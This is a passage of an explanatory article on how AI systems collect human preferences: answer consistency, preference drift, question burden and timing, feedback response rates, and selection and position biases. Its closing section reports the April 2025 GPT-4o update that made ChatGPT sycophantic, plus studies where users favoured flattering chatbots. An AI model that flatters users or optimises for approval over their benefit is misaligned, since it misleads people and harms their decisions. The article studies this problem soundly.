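In the three-day retest, people picked the same reply again in 51 of 75 cases. If they had been guessing every time, they would have picked the same reply at most half the time on average, and that many matches would occur only about once in a thousand attempts. At least some of the answers therefore reflected preferences that lasted three days, even if others were guesses.

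### What a loop can do with a changed answer

Repeating a question half an hour later in the same session helps to detect guessing, but it can't detect a change in people's answers that takes a week. A learning loop can detect this slower change, but only if the developer deliberately repeats old questions, because the options change as the policy improves.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each annotator's questions repeats, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other questions between a question and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to detect guessing, because someone who guesses would have less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer both times on 16 or more. They give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency, since someone who matches on 16 of 20 could have a true rate from about 58% to 92%.

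Varying the delay helps to separate noise from change. If people agree with themselves 80% of the time after a day and 80% after a month, their preferences are probably stable and their answers noisy. If agreement falls from 80% to 65%, some preferences have probably changed. (The system itself may have caused the change through what it has shown them.)

A system that gives every answer equal weight lags behind a person's current preferences once they start to drift. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 of 50 comparisons. They compared two methods of active query selection with random questions. All three methods continued to learn from every answer since the start.

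When the options had five features, the better active method overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons on average, even after a complete change of preferences. With ten features, both active methods often did no better than random questions after the change, and sometimes did worse. They were choosing new questions based on answers that no longer applied.

The kind of noise also mattered. The better active method still beat random questions when the simulated people made errors mainly on close calls, but it rarely did when the weight they gave to each feature shifted a little before every answer. Keswani and colleagues used no human participants, so their study shows how such changes would affect a learner but not how often they occur in real people.

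One remedy is to give old answers less weight. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, an answer counts about half as much after 14 more answers and a tenth as much after 45. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder version for Atari games, training on only the latest 3,000 answers.

Discounting older answers wastes useful information if the person's preferences haven't changed. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the system's estimates never become more precise than they would be with about 39 equally weighted answers, however many it collects. With this discount, when the system estimates how often someone prefers one style to another, chance typically shifts the result by 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 answers without discounting.

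A system can therefore react too quickly or too slowly when someone's answers change. Suppose someone picks the warmer of two photo edits eight times out of ten in March and four times out of ten in April. Even if their taste hadn't changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time. A system that adjusts immediately may respond to noise and give the person a different style every month, while one that waits for stronger evidence will keep applying the old style to someone whose taste really has changed. Active selection makes the problem harder because it tends to choose close calls, where people's answers are least consistent.

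A cautious system would treat the first unexpected answer as a reason to ask again on another day. It would adopt the new preference only after several answers pointed the same way, or sooner if the person said outright that their taste had changed. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one session may be enough when people have clear preferences or when 80–90% stability is acceptable, but not for questions as serious as who gets a kidney.

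None of these studies compares how consistently people answer in a loop and in a single session. Boerstler and colleagues came closest, but all their participants attended repeated sessions and no system adapted to their answers. A direct test would randomly assign people to answer the same number of questions either in one sitting or over several weeks with a system that learns from them. Everyone would then answer an identical set of questions twice, a week apart. If the people in the loop agreed with themselves more often, practice with the system might have helped them form firmer preferences or taught them to repeat their answers out of habit.

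## How many questions will people answer, and when should a system ask?

Suppose a household robot is learning where a woman likes things kept. While she is writing an email, it asks her whether a mug belongs on the upper or lower shelf. Answering takes about three seconds of her **time** and some **mental effort** to picture both shelves. The question is also an **interruption**, so she has to find her place in the email again. If the robot keeps asking, she may feel a **loss of control**, since the robot now decides what they talk about and when.

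Machine-learning researchers usually measure burden by counting queries, which works well enough for paid annotators who do nothing but answer. But the count doesn't reflect how time and effort vary with the answer format and with how closely matched the options are. It also doesn't reflect whether a system asks someone about a mug when she is in the middle of an email or when she is putting the dishes away.

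In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much counting questions misses when AI agents handle tasks such as customer service. In their burden score, each question adds one unit, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it isn't worth asking, for example because the customer has already answered it or the agent could look it up. A language model scores the two additions. Two professional annotators then compared pairs of conversations. They judged the questions in the conversation with more of them to be more burdensome 91% of the time, but found that conversation as a whole more tiring only 62.5% of the time.

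When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of the answers that chose between the two. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted this almost as well on its own (74%), while their word count did little better than chance (57%). But the annotators read transcripts of conversations with simulated customers and were never interrupted or made to give up control, so the study covers only part of the burden of being asked questions.

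### A robot that asks every turn, sometimes, or only when invited

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, studied control directly, using Simon, the humanoid robot that later asked people about kitchen skills. In their pilot study, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, they had found signs that a robot's questions could upset the balance between teacher and learner. In the main experiment, 24 people taught Simon four concepts with coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking. Simon asked its own questions by requesting that the teacher swap one of the shapes for another, and the teacher could ignore these requests.

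Each person taught Simon in four ways:

- **No questions:** Simon only listened and answered tests.
- **Every turn:** Simon made a request after every example.
- **Under certain conditions:** Simon made a request if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of all possible examples would teach it nothing.
- **By invitation:** Simon made a request only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

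Simon learned significantly better with questions than without. When it asked none, only six of the 24 teachers taught it the exact concept, and people tended to overestimate how much it had learned. When it asked questions, people tended to underestimate how much it had learned and kept teaching after it knew the concept, so the questions didn't save a significant amount of time. How well Simon learned didn't differ significantly between the three ways of asking, though Cakmak and colleagues think a harder task might reveal a difference.

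But the teachers felt differently about the three. They rated who had control on a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did). Asking every turn was rated 4.46, and teachers felt significantly less in control than in any other mode. Some liked this, including one who found it "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded. Some people found conditional questions balanced, while others found them random. When participants had to choose between conditional questions and questions by invitation, two-thirds chose invitation, though inviting questions took extra time and people sometimes forgot to do it.

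People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked every turn, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked fewer. One likely reason is that Simon could request only one swap at a time, so some requests were only steps towards a useful example, and these made up more of the total in the other two modes. Teachers often noticed such requests, and some tested Simon on the example it had requested and found that it could already answer correctly. Another possible reason is that people who had led the lesson from the beginning didn't want to give up the lead later.

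In this comparison, everyone first taught without questions, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each mode also always used the same concept, so an easier concept could have made a mode look better. Simon's questions had correct answers, whereas someone asked about her preferences may still be working out what she likes. She might mind a constant stream of questions more, or might welcome the help.

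### Questions that benefit somebody else

Simon's questions were at least about the concept the person was teaching. A robot could also ask about something else it may need later. *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such questions are worthwhile and whether people object to them.

In their game, a person described one of four objects on a table, and the robot asked questions about other objects nearby before guessing which of the four the person meant. One version asked three questions, all about words in the description. If the person said "a blue cylinder", it could ask only about "blue" and "cylinder". The other, inquisitive version asked five questions and could ask about any word it had heard before, such as "heavy". Thirty people each played two games with one version, in three rounds,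 and the researchers retrained both versions between rounds.

In the third round, both versions asked three questions and stayed on topic, so they differed only in what they had learned earlier. The inquisitive version still guessed correctly more often. Over the whole experiment, it beat the 25% expected from chance, while the other version did slightly worse than chance. People also found the inquisitive robot more fun and were more willing to use one like it. In the second round, when it could go off topic, they were slightly more likely to say that it asked too many questions. This didn't happen in the first round, when it asked two extra questions but stayed on topic. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the number of questions matters less than whether they seem worth asking.

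These results are only suggestive, since each version made just ten guesses per round. The inquisitive robot also collected about 100 answers in the first two rounds, compared with about 60 for the other, so its advantage may come partly from asking more questions rather than from going off topic.

Off-topic questions help only if the topic comes up again. Here it often did. Of the 70 different words people used in the third round, 46 had appeared in earlier rounds. But each round had new participants, so the people who answered the extra questions did not get the better robot themselves.

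### Fitting questions around other work

Simon's teachers had nothing else to do. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, gave 12 people a second job. While a robot learned to sort cups by colour, they copied lists of words by hand at another table, and walked over to tell the robot whether an action was good or bad. Each person tried three arrangements, and the robot took 12 actions in each:

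| Who decided when to give feedback | Actions judged | Words copied | Annoyance (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 5.8 | 77 | 1.83 |
| The robot, at regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 | 1.50 |
| The robot, when it was unsure | 3.0 | 136 | 1.33 |

In the last arrangement, the robot asked only when no action in its current situation had earned more approval than disapproval, and it left a gap between requests. People copied 77.5% more words than when they decided for themselves, and gave 48.5% less feedback. Most of the gain in words came from having the robot ask at regular intervals, which alone raised the number by 57%. Asking only when unsure raised it by another 13%. The differences in annoyance weren't significant. The robot learned about equally well in all three arrangements, but with only 12 actions there was little room for a difference to appear.

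This seems to conflict with the finding that Simon's teachers preferred questions only when they invited them. The second job probably explains the difference. If someone with other work controls when the robot asks questions, she has to keep remembering to check on it.

The cup-sorting robot timed its requests by its own uncertainty, regardless of what the person was doing. Other researchers have looked for moments when people mind interruptions less. *Mobile-Based Experience Sampling for Behaviour Research* (2015) cites a study in which body-worn sensors detected when people switched activities, and people reacted more favourably to interruptions at those moments. It also cites evidence that their reaction depends on how many interruptions they have recently had, so even a well-timed question can be unwelcome if it follows too many others. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems*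 (2017), one person may not mind interruptions at work while another finds them seriously disruptive.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in software development. For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after a commit, when a developer records a finished piece of work, and dismissed 62% of those that came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. Timing may not be the only reason, since someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want more of it. The assistant was also offering help, and people may have less patience when it asks for help instead. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*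 (2025) holds suggestions back when a developer is typing fast, correcting a lot or running into many errors.

### Interrupting people to learn when not to interrupt them

In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) compared four rules for choosing when to ask. Their program, BusyBody, learned to predict when someone was too busy for an interruption, and it learned this by interrupting people to ask whether they were busy. The results cover 37 people at the researchers' organisation over two weeks, with nine or ten people for each rule:

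| Rule | Questions per person | Answered "busy" | Accuracy of predictions | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random times | 256 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When the prediction was uncertain | 208 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When the benefit exceeded the cost | 169 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| The same, with selective forgetting | 36 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The last two rules estimated how much an answer would improve future predictions and compared this with the cost of interrupting, which the researchers set at $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not. The fourth rule could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted and bring them back later, for instance when someone moved their laptop from the office to their home and back. It was about as accurate as the other rules with far fewer questions.

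People found the fourth rule less annoying than the other three combined, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The true difference may be larger, because BusyBody also asked everyone two questions an hour at random to test the predictions, and people couldn't tell these from the rest. That makes 16 test questions in an eight-hour day, so people in the fourth group mostly saw questions that their rule hadn't chosen.

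### When is a question worth asking?

The cost–benefit rule applies to preference queries in general. A system should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the person. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents built on language models, which have to choose between acting on an incomplete request and asking the user to clarify it. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

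In a simple case with two options, the system should ask if

$$n \times L \times (q - p) > c$$

where *n* is the number of times the system will use the answer, *L* is the cost of a mistake, *p* is the chance that the system's default is right, *q* is the chance that the person's answer is right, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose a program chooses between two layouts for someone's documents. Its default is right with a probability of 0.7, fixing a wrong layout takes her 10 seconds, and answering a question takes her 4 seconds. If the program doesn't ask, she spends an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 seconds per document fixing layouts.

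| | Saved on one document | After the cost of asking | Saved on five documents | After the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer always right | 3 seconds | −1 second | 15 seconds | +11 seconds |
| Answer right 80% of the time | 1 second | −3 seconds | 5 seconds | +1 second |

If she will use the layout only once, the program shouldn't ask, even if her answer would be perfect. If she will use it for five documents, asking is well worth it when her answer is sure to be right, but barely worth it when her answer is right 80% of the time. The 80% figure is realistic, since the three-day retest of chatbot replies implied it under the simplest assumptions. If her answers were right only 65% of the time, asking would be useless, because no answer should change the program's choice.

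The timing of a question changes *c*. If she is busy and the question takes 8 seconds of her time instead of 4, asking saves time overall from the third document if her answer is always right, but only from the ninth if it is right 80% of the time. At 4 seconds per question, asking three times to raise her accuracy from 80% to about 90% saves more time than asking once only if she will use the layout for at least nine documents.

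But a real system has to estimate all of these numbers. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method of Dong and colleagues for their customer-service tests, it didn't reduce the demand on users' attention at all. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%. A hard limit on the number of questions worked better, since it requires no estimates. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%.

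With these limits, the agents kept 86–94% of their score, but they would have earned much of that score without asking anything. They kept 49% of the improvement from asking questions when allowed one, 71% when allowed two and 80% when allowed three. The right limit also depends on the model. On telecom problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

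Because a limit doesn't help an agent choose its questions, Zhang and colleagues had the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before asking it. This reduced the cost by another 13% with little loss in the score. In the shopping tasks, however, the agents' main problem was that they asked too few useful questions. Even without a limit, they discovered only 31% of what the simulated shoppers wanted.

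### Why people ignore requests for feedback

The calculation changes when the benefit goes to other people. If a chatbot asks someone to rate a reply, the rating might improve a future model for millions of users, so the developer has a strong reason to ask. But the person who answers spends the 4 seconds and may never notice an improvement.

People rarely rate an assistant's replies while they are working. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used a coding assistant over nine weeks. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers used them on only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think the developers had little motivation to interrupt their work. They suggest inferring satisfaction from what people type anyway, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" A language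 model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human judgement 75% of the time in a sample. This adds no work for the user, but a complaint seldom shows what the person would have preferred.

People can be far more willing to give feedback when they have agreed to help. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis in which researchers asked participants to submit a feedback form for each completed analysis and received 96 forms for 111 conversations. A low response rate in a product therefore doesn't mean that people can't answer, but those who do may differ from those who don't.

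Motivation is only part of the explanation, because some people never see the request or don't understand it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 AI products and features, including six from eBay, and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They also had 24 eBay staff evaluate some of the others, then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. They identified several reasons why people overlook or ignore requests:

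- **They can't find the button.** Some products show it only when the user hovers over the reply or presses on it for a while, and others put it in a menu. Some participants overlooked thumbs that lay on top of an image.
- **They don't know what it is for.** Some participants took the thumbs for a simple vote and looked elsewhere when they wanted to report something serious. Others couldn't tell whether they were rating one reply or the whole feature.
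- **They see no benefit.** A message such as "your feedback will help improve the model" offers the user nothing directly, and some participants doubted that anyone would read their comments.
- **The form asks too much.** Some forms require a written comment or use terms such as "overactive refusal".

The prototype put the thumbs where people could see them without opening a menu. All participants noticed them when they were directly below the AI's output, and a text label made them easier to notice. After choosing a thumb, people could pick from eight common problems or add a comment. The form marked both as optional, so people could decide how much effort to make. A thank-you message confirmed that the feedback had arrived and gave them about six seconds to take it back.

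Participants said a form designed for AI features made them more confident that the company would use their feedback. They preferred thumbs up or down to a five-star scale, which one described as having "too many shades of gray". But most didn't realise they could pick more than one problem, and many missed the link for withdrawing feedback.

The study doesn't show that the prototype would get more answers. The researchers asked each participant to imagine a problem and report it, and paid them $50 for the session, so nobody had to decide whether a report was worth the trouble. Measuring that would require eBay to show the old and new forms to randomly chosen users and compare how many respond. (eBay funded the work and employs two of the authors, but the outside researchers ran the user tests.)

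### Many small questions or one long session?

Grouping questions reduces how often people have to return to their work. Suppose a system has 30 questions, each takes 4 seconds to answer, and a person needs 20 seconds to resume her work after an interruption. Asking the questions one at a time takes 12 minutes of her time, asking them in six groups of five takes 4 minutes, and asking them all in one session takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

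In a long session, people get tired and have to answer questions away from the situations those questions are about. Researchers who study daily life also have to choose between asking people in the moment and asking them later in one sitting. Karapanos (2012), in *Beyond Experience Sampling*, notes that asking in the moment avoids errors of memory but is a heavy burden and may change the experience itself. When people instead go back over their whole day in one sitting, their answers are reasonably close to those they give in the moment. Karapanos proposes recording what people do and using the record to help them remember.

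A system can ask about preferences later if it can show the options again. A photo editor could save two versions of a picture and ask about them in the evening. A hearing aid can't easily do the same for a noisy restaurant, because the wearer can no longer hear it by then.

In Kapoor and Horvitz's survey, 24 of 36 participants said BusyBody would be better if it asked questions only during a short training phase. The group with the fewest questions split five to five, and it had more or less had a short training phase already. On average, the fourth rule asked this group 35.9 of its 36 questions in the first week, then almost stopped because further answers were no longer worth the interruption. It could have started again if the person's circumstances had changed.

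A household robot could follow the same pattern, with a session of questions when it arrives and a few more at natural breaks, such as after dinner. It should interrupt someone writing an email only when a mistake would be serious. If the interruption takes a minute of the person's time and the robot's default is wrong 30% of the time, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be worse for the person than losing 200 seconds. A question about the mug can wait, but the robot should ask before it puts a crystal glass in the dishwasher.

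## Who answers, what are they shown, and how does that bias the data?

A household robot that asks its questions after dinner gets most of its answers from whoever clears the table. If that is usually the same person, the robot will put the mugs where that person likes them. Asking on more evenings doesn't correct this bias. The choice of which pairs of options to show, the layout of the screen, the standard people judge by, the question itself, and the way a developer combines the answers can all cause similar errors.

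### When answering is voluntary

Suppose a chatbot company shows 1,000 users two styles of reply, and 700 prefer style A while 300 prefer style B. If 2% of those who prefer A and 6% of those who prefer B click on the style they like, the company receives 14 votes for A and 18 for B, so A gets 44% of the vote even though 70% of users prefer it.

The bias comes from the difference between the two groups' response rates, not from the rates being low. If both groups answered 2% of the time, A would win by 14 to 6. If the company knew both rates, it could remove the bias by dividing the number of answers from each group by that group's rate, which gives 14/0.02 = 700 and 18/0.06 = 300. But to know the rates, it would have to know what the people who didn't answer prefer.

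If the company knows which users are new or pay for a subscription, it can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. This fully corrects the bias only if, within each group, people who prefer A are as likely to answer as people who prefer B. If B's supporters are three times as likely to answer in every group, the weighting leaves that bias in place.

A small sample with a high response rate is safer. Suppose the company pays 100 randomly chosen users to answer. 80 of them do, and 56 of those prefer A. Support for A in the sample is then 56% if the other 20 all prefer B, and 76% if they all prefer A. The 32 voluntary answers from 1,000 users are compatible with support for A anywhere from 1.4% to 98.2%. But people who answer for money may care less about the replies than people with a request of their own.

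Arena, the chatbot comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, assigns two models to each prompt at random and reveals their names only after the user votes, which gives people a reason to vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 115,396 of these comparisons to estimate what users like. They point out that people may be more likely to vote when a reply suits their tastes. Random assignment doesn't control which users vote, so the researchers have to assume that voters have the same mix of tastes whichever replies they saw. Arena's users also chose to visit the site, so their preferences may differ from other people's.

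*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a programming tool that shows two suggestions for the next piece of code. When the programmer accepts one, the tool counts that as a vote for it, so no separate vote is needed. This collects a judgement from everyone who uses a suggestion, but not from programmers who ignore both and type their own code.

One-time calibration has less voluntary response bias if the developer recruits people for a session and nearly all of them finish it. If it relies on an optional survey, it has the same bias as a loop. A loop can also lose feedback from dissatisfied users because they stop using the system. Suppose the company adopts style B after the vote, and 40% of the people who prefer A stop using the chatbot. At the same response rates, the next vote would be about 8 for A and 18 for B, so B's lead would grow even though nobody had changed their mind.

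### Which pairs people see

Active query selection tends to pick close or unusual cases. Suppose people prefer a new model's reply 90% of the time on four prompts out of five, and half the time on the rest. The new model wins 82% of comparisons on typical prompts. If the system spends 80% of its questions on the close cases, the new model wins only 58% of the recorded comparisons. Another developer who treats the data as a fair sample will conclude that the new model is barely an improvement.

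The choice of questions is less likely to bias the system that asked them. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the answer to each pair from the two options in it, so extra questions about close pairs make the estimates for those pairs more precise without biasing them. This holds only if the formula describes people well. In the earlier example, where a reward model fits a straight line to the length of summaries, the slope would depend on which lengths the system asked about most.

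Raw counts of wins can also mislead. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that learns a user's tastes from 40 comparisons. Each comparison pairs a reply from the model the system currently rates best for the user with a reply from one of the other nine models, chosen at random. Suppose all ten models are equally good, the same one remains the favourite throughout, and the user always picks a winner. The favourite would win about 20 times and each of the others about twice, because the favourite took part in every comparison. Dividing each model's wins by the number of comparisons it took part in would correctly give about 50% for every model.

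A developer can correct for adaptive selection by recording each question's chance of being asked and giving more weight to answers to the questions that were less likely to be asked. In the example with the new model, each answer about a clear case would count four times and each answer about a close case a quarter, which restores the 82%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 weighted answers estimate the win rate about as well as fewer than 500 answers on random prompts. It can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection. Asghari and colleagues' system, for example, always asked about the most disputed pair among 16 replies, so no weight can recover what people would have said about the other pairs.

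A simpler method is to set aside some questions for random pairs, as Kapoor and Horvitz did when BusyBody asked everyone two random questions an hour. If 100 of 1,000 questions are random, chance typically shifts an 82% win rate estimated from those 100 by about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a 24-point error. However, the system learns less from each random question, and people still have to answer it.

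One-time calibration avoids this bias if the developer draws all the pairs at random before training. The answers are then a fair sample for the starting policy, but not for the tuned one. If the developer uses active selection in that one session, the data will be as unrepresentative as data collected in a loop.

### Where the options appear

Some people may pick the upper or left-hand option because they see it first. To prevent this from favouring one model, *Copilot Arena* puts the two suggestions in random order. It also waits until both are complete before showing either, so that the faster model doesn't win votes for its speed. This makes the comparison of quality fairer, but it leaves out speed, which programmers also care about.

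Whether a reply appeared on the left or right made almost no difference on Arena. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that appearing on the right adds 0.02 to a reply's latent utility, which raises its chance of beating an equally good reply from 50% to 50.5%. But Arena's voters had volunteered to judge two full replies side by side. A programmer who glances at two lines of code while typing might be much more inclined to take the top one.

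The order in which people try several systems can also affect which one they prefer. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three chatbots and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The researchers found no sign that people favoured the first one they tried (p = 0.81). Chance alone would typically shift the share who picked the first by about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

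A position effect does the most harm when a system always shows its current best option in the same place. Suppose 60% of people would choose a new photo edit over the current one on its merits, but one person in five picks whatever is on the left. If the current edit is always on the left, the new one gets 48% of the choices and loses, whereas it would get 58% and win if the system assigned sides at random.

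Randomising spreads the careless choices evenly between the options but doesn't remove them, which is why the new edit gets 58% instead of 60%. People can also have strong habits even when the average effect is near zero. If one person in ten always picks the left-hand option and another always picks the right-hand one, the two cancel out in a large dataset, but a system that adapts to either person learns nothing about what they like. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped would reveal the habit, but it would require extra questions. One-time calibration is generally just as vulnerable to position effects, although it has no current favourite to keep in a fixed place.

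### When the system gets better

People may also judge a system against what it did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that the numerical marks people gave a learning agent depended on its current policy. A 2021 survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explains this as a teaching strategy in which the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then marks it down once the agent can do better.

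In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy, and *V* is what it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose a robot is learning to lay the table, and its trainer gives marks equal to the advantage:

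| Action | Expected reward | Mark early on (average reward 1) | Mark later (average reward 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork on the table, wrong place | 5 | +4 | −3 |
| Fork in the right place | 10 | +9 | +2 |

The trainer is consistent, but a robot that treats each mark as the fixed value of an action will misread the marks. If it got +4 for putting the fork in the wrong place in early lessons and +2 for putting it in the right place in later ones, it will conclude that the wrong place is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) cites this kind of misreading as a reason learners can forget behaviour they have already acquired.

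The COACH algorithm treats each mark as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the robot's current behaviour. A mark of +4 makes the action more probable, and −3 makes it less probable. The algorithm never has to assign the action a permanent value. MacGlashan and colleagues, who developed COACH, report that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, when people give feedback of this kind. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

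The TurtleBot case study shows that people can teach this way, but not that their marks match the advantage closely. A trainer who overestimates the robot will mark it too harshly. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people picture the agent's current policy and how that picture differs from the actual policy. The 2019 follow-up, which uses deep neural networks, describes the marks as a comparison with the behaviour the trainer ultimately wants, which would be a steadier standard. It also isn't clear how far the effect carries over from training a robot in person to using a chatbot for months.

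Comparisons between two options avoid most of the problem. In the table, the right place scores 5 points more than the wrong place both early and late, because the standard affects both marks equally and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when people can reject both options, and Arena users called both replies bad in 15% of comparisons. Fradkin and colleagues combined data from 2024 and 2025, using a formula in which the appeal of "both bad" can depend on the prompt but not on the date. If people expected more by 2025, they would have rejected replies they accepted a year earlier, and the formula couldn't account for this as a change in standards.

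A system that needs ratings can check whether people's standards have changed by occasionally asking them to rate an old outcome again. If someone gave a photo edit 70 in March and gives the same edit 55 in June, their standard may have risen. One drop could also be noise, so the system would need to repeat several old outcomes. Changing standards cause much less bias in one-time calibration because the system doesn't improve while people are answering, although seeing a range of options can still shift their standards.

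### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply when they read it, but people can like replies that don't benefit them. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

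The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If that share falls to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.70. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish the real ones.)

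Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users liked the model. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The trial therefore partly measured what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

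The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI describes this explanation as an early assessment and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so the signal is a plausible but unproven contributor. The company still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

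In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy before each release, pay more attention to testers' impressions, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if user trials went well. It also planned early trials for people who opt in, which would bring back the problem of voluntary response. OpenAI made these promises within days of the failure, so they aren't evidence that the new process works.

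The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more, and were keener to use the chatbot again. They felt they had learned more from the challenging chatbot, and wrote longer and more developed replies to it. The default chatbot had roughly the same effects as the validating one.

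So a developer who asks "Would you use this again?" would pick the validating chatbot, while one who asks "How much did you learn?" would pick the challenging one. But the participants reported their own learning after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they made better decisions. People can write longer replies because they are thinking harder or because they are defending themselves. Lee also points out that not every conversation is for learning, and someone who has had a hard day may just need comfort.

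Other experiments found the same preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of the 500 participants chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Stanford (2026) reports an experiment with more than 2,400 people, some of whom discussed dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which other users had unanimously judged the poster to be in the wrong. People trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to return to that chatbot for similar questions, but also said they were less likely to apologise to the other person. Users can therefore rate a reply highly even when the result is worse for someone else.

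One correction is to ask later whether a reply helped. Someone who asked for advice about a quarrel could say a week afterwards whether things had improved. But fewer people will answer by then, and people whose quarrel ended well may be more willing to respond. Those who do answer also can't know what would have happened with different advice. To find that out, a developer would have to randomly assign people to different versions of the system and compare their results.

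Developers can also counteract sycophancy in the model itself. Lee describes a study by De la Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models and no real users. Replies that affirmed delusions fell by 73.8% when the models were instructed not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user. However, the instruction doesn't change the preference data. If people then give the less agreeable model lower ratings, further training on those ratings will work against the instruction.

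Asking only once doesn't prevent this bias. Lee cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which human evaluators tended to choose replies that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic reply over a correct one. Developers who collected such comparisons once would at least have time to look for the bias before training, whereas a system that keeps learning can keep adding approval clicks to its data. But only a system that stays in contact with people can ask them whether last week's advice helped.

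### Averaging people who want different things

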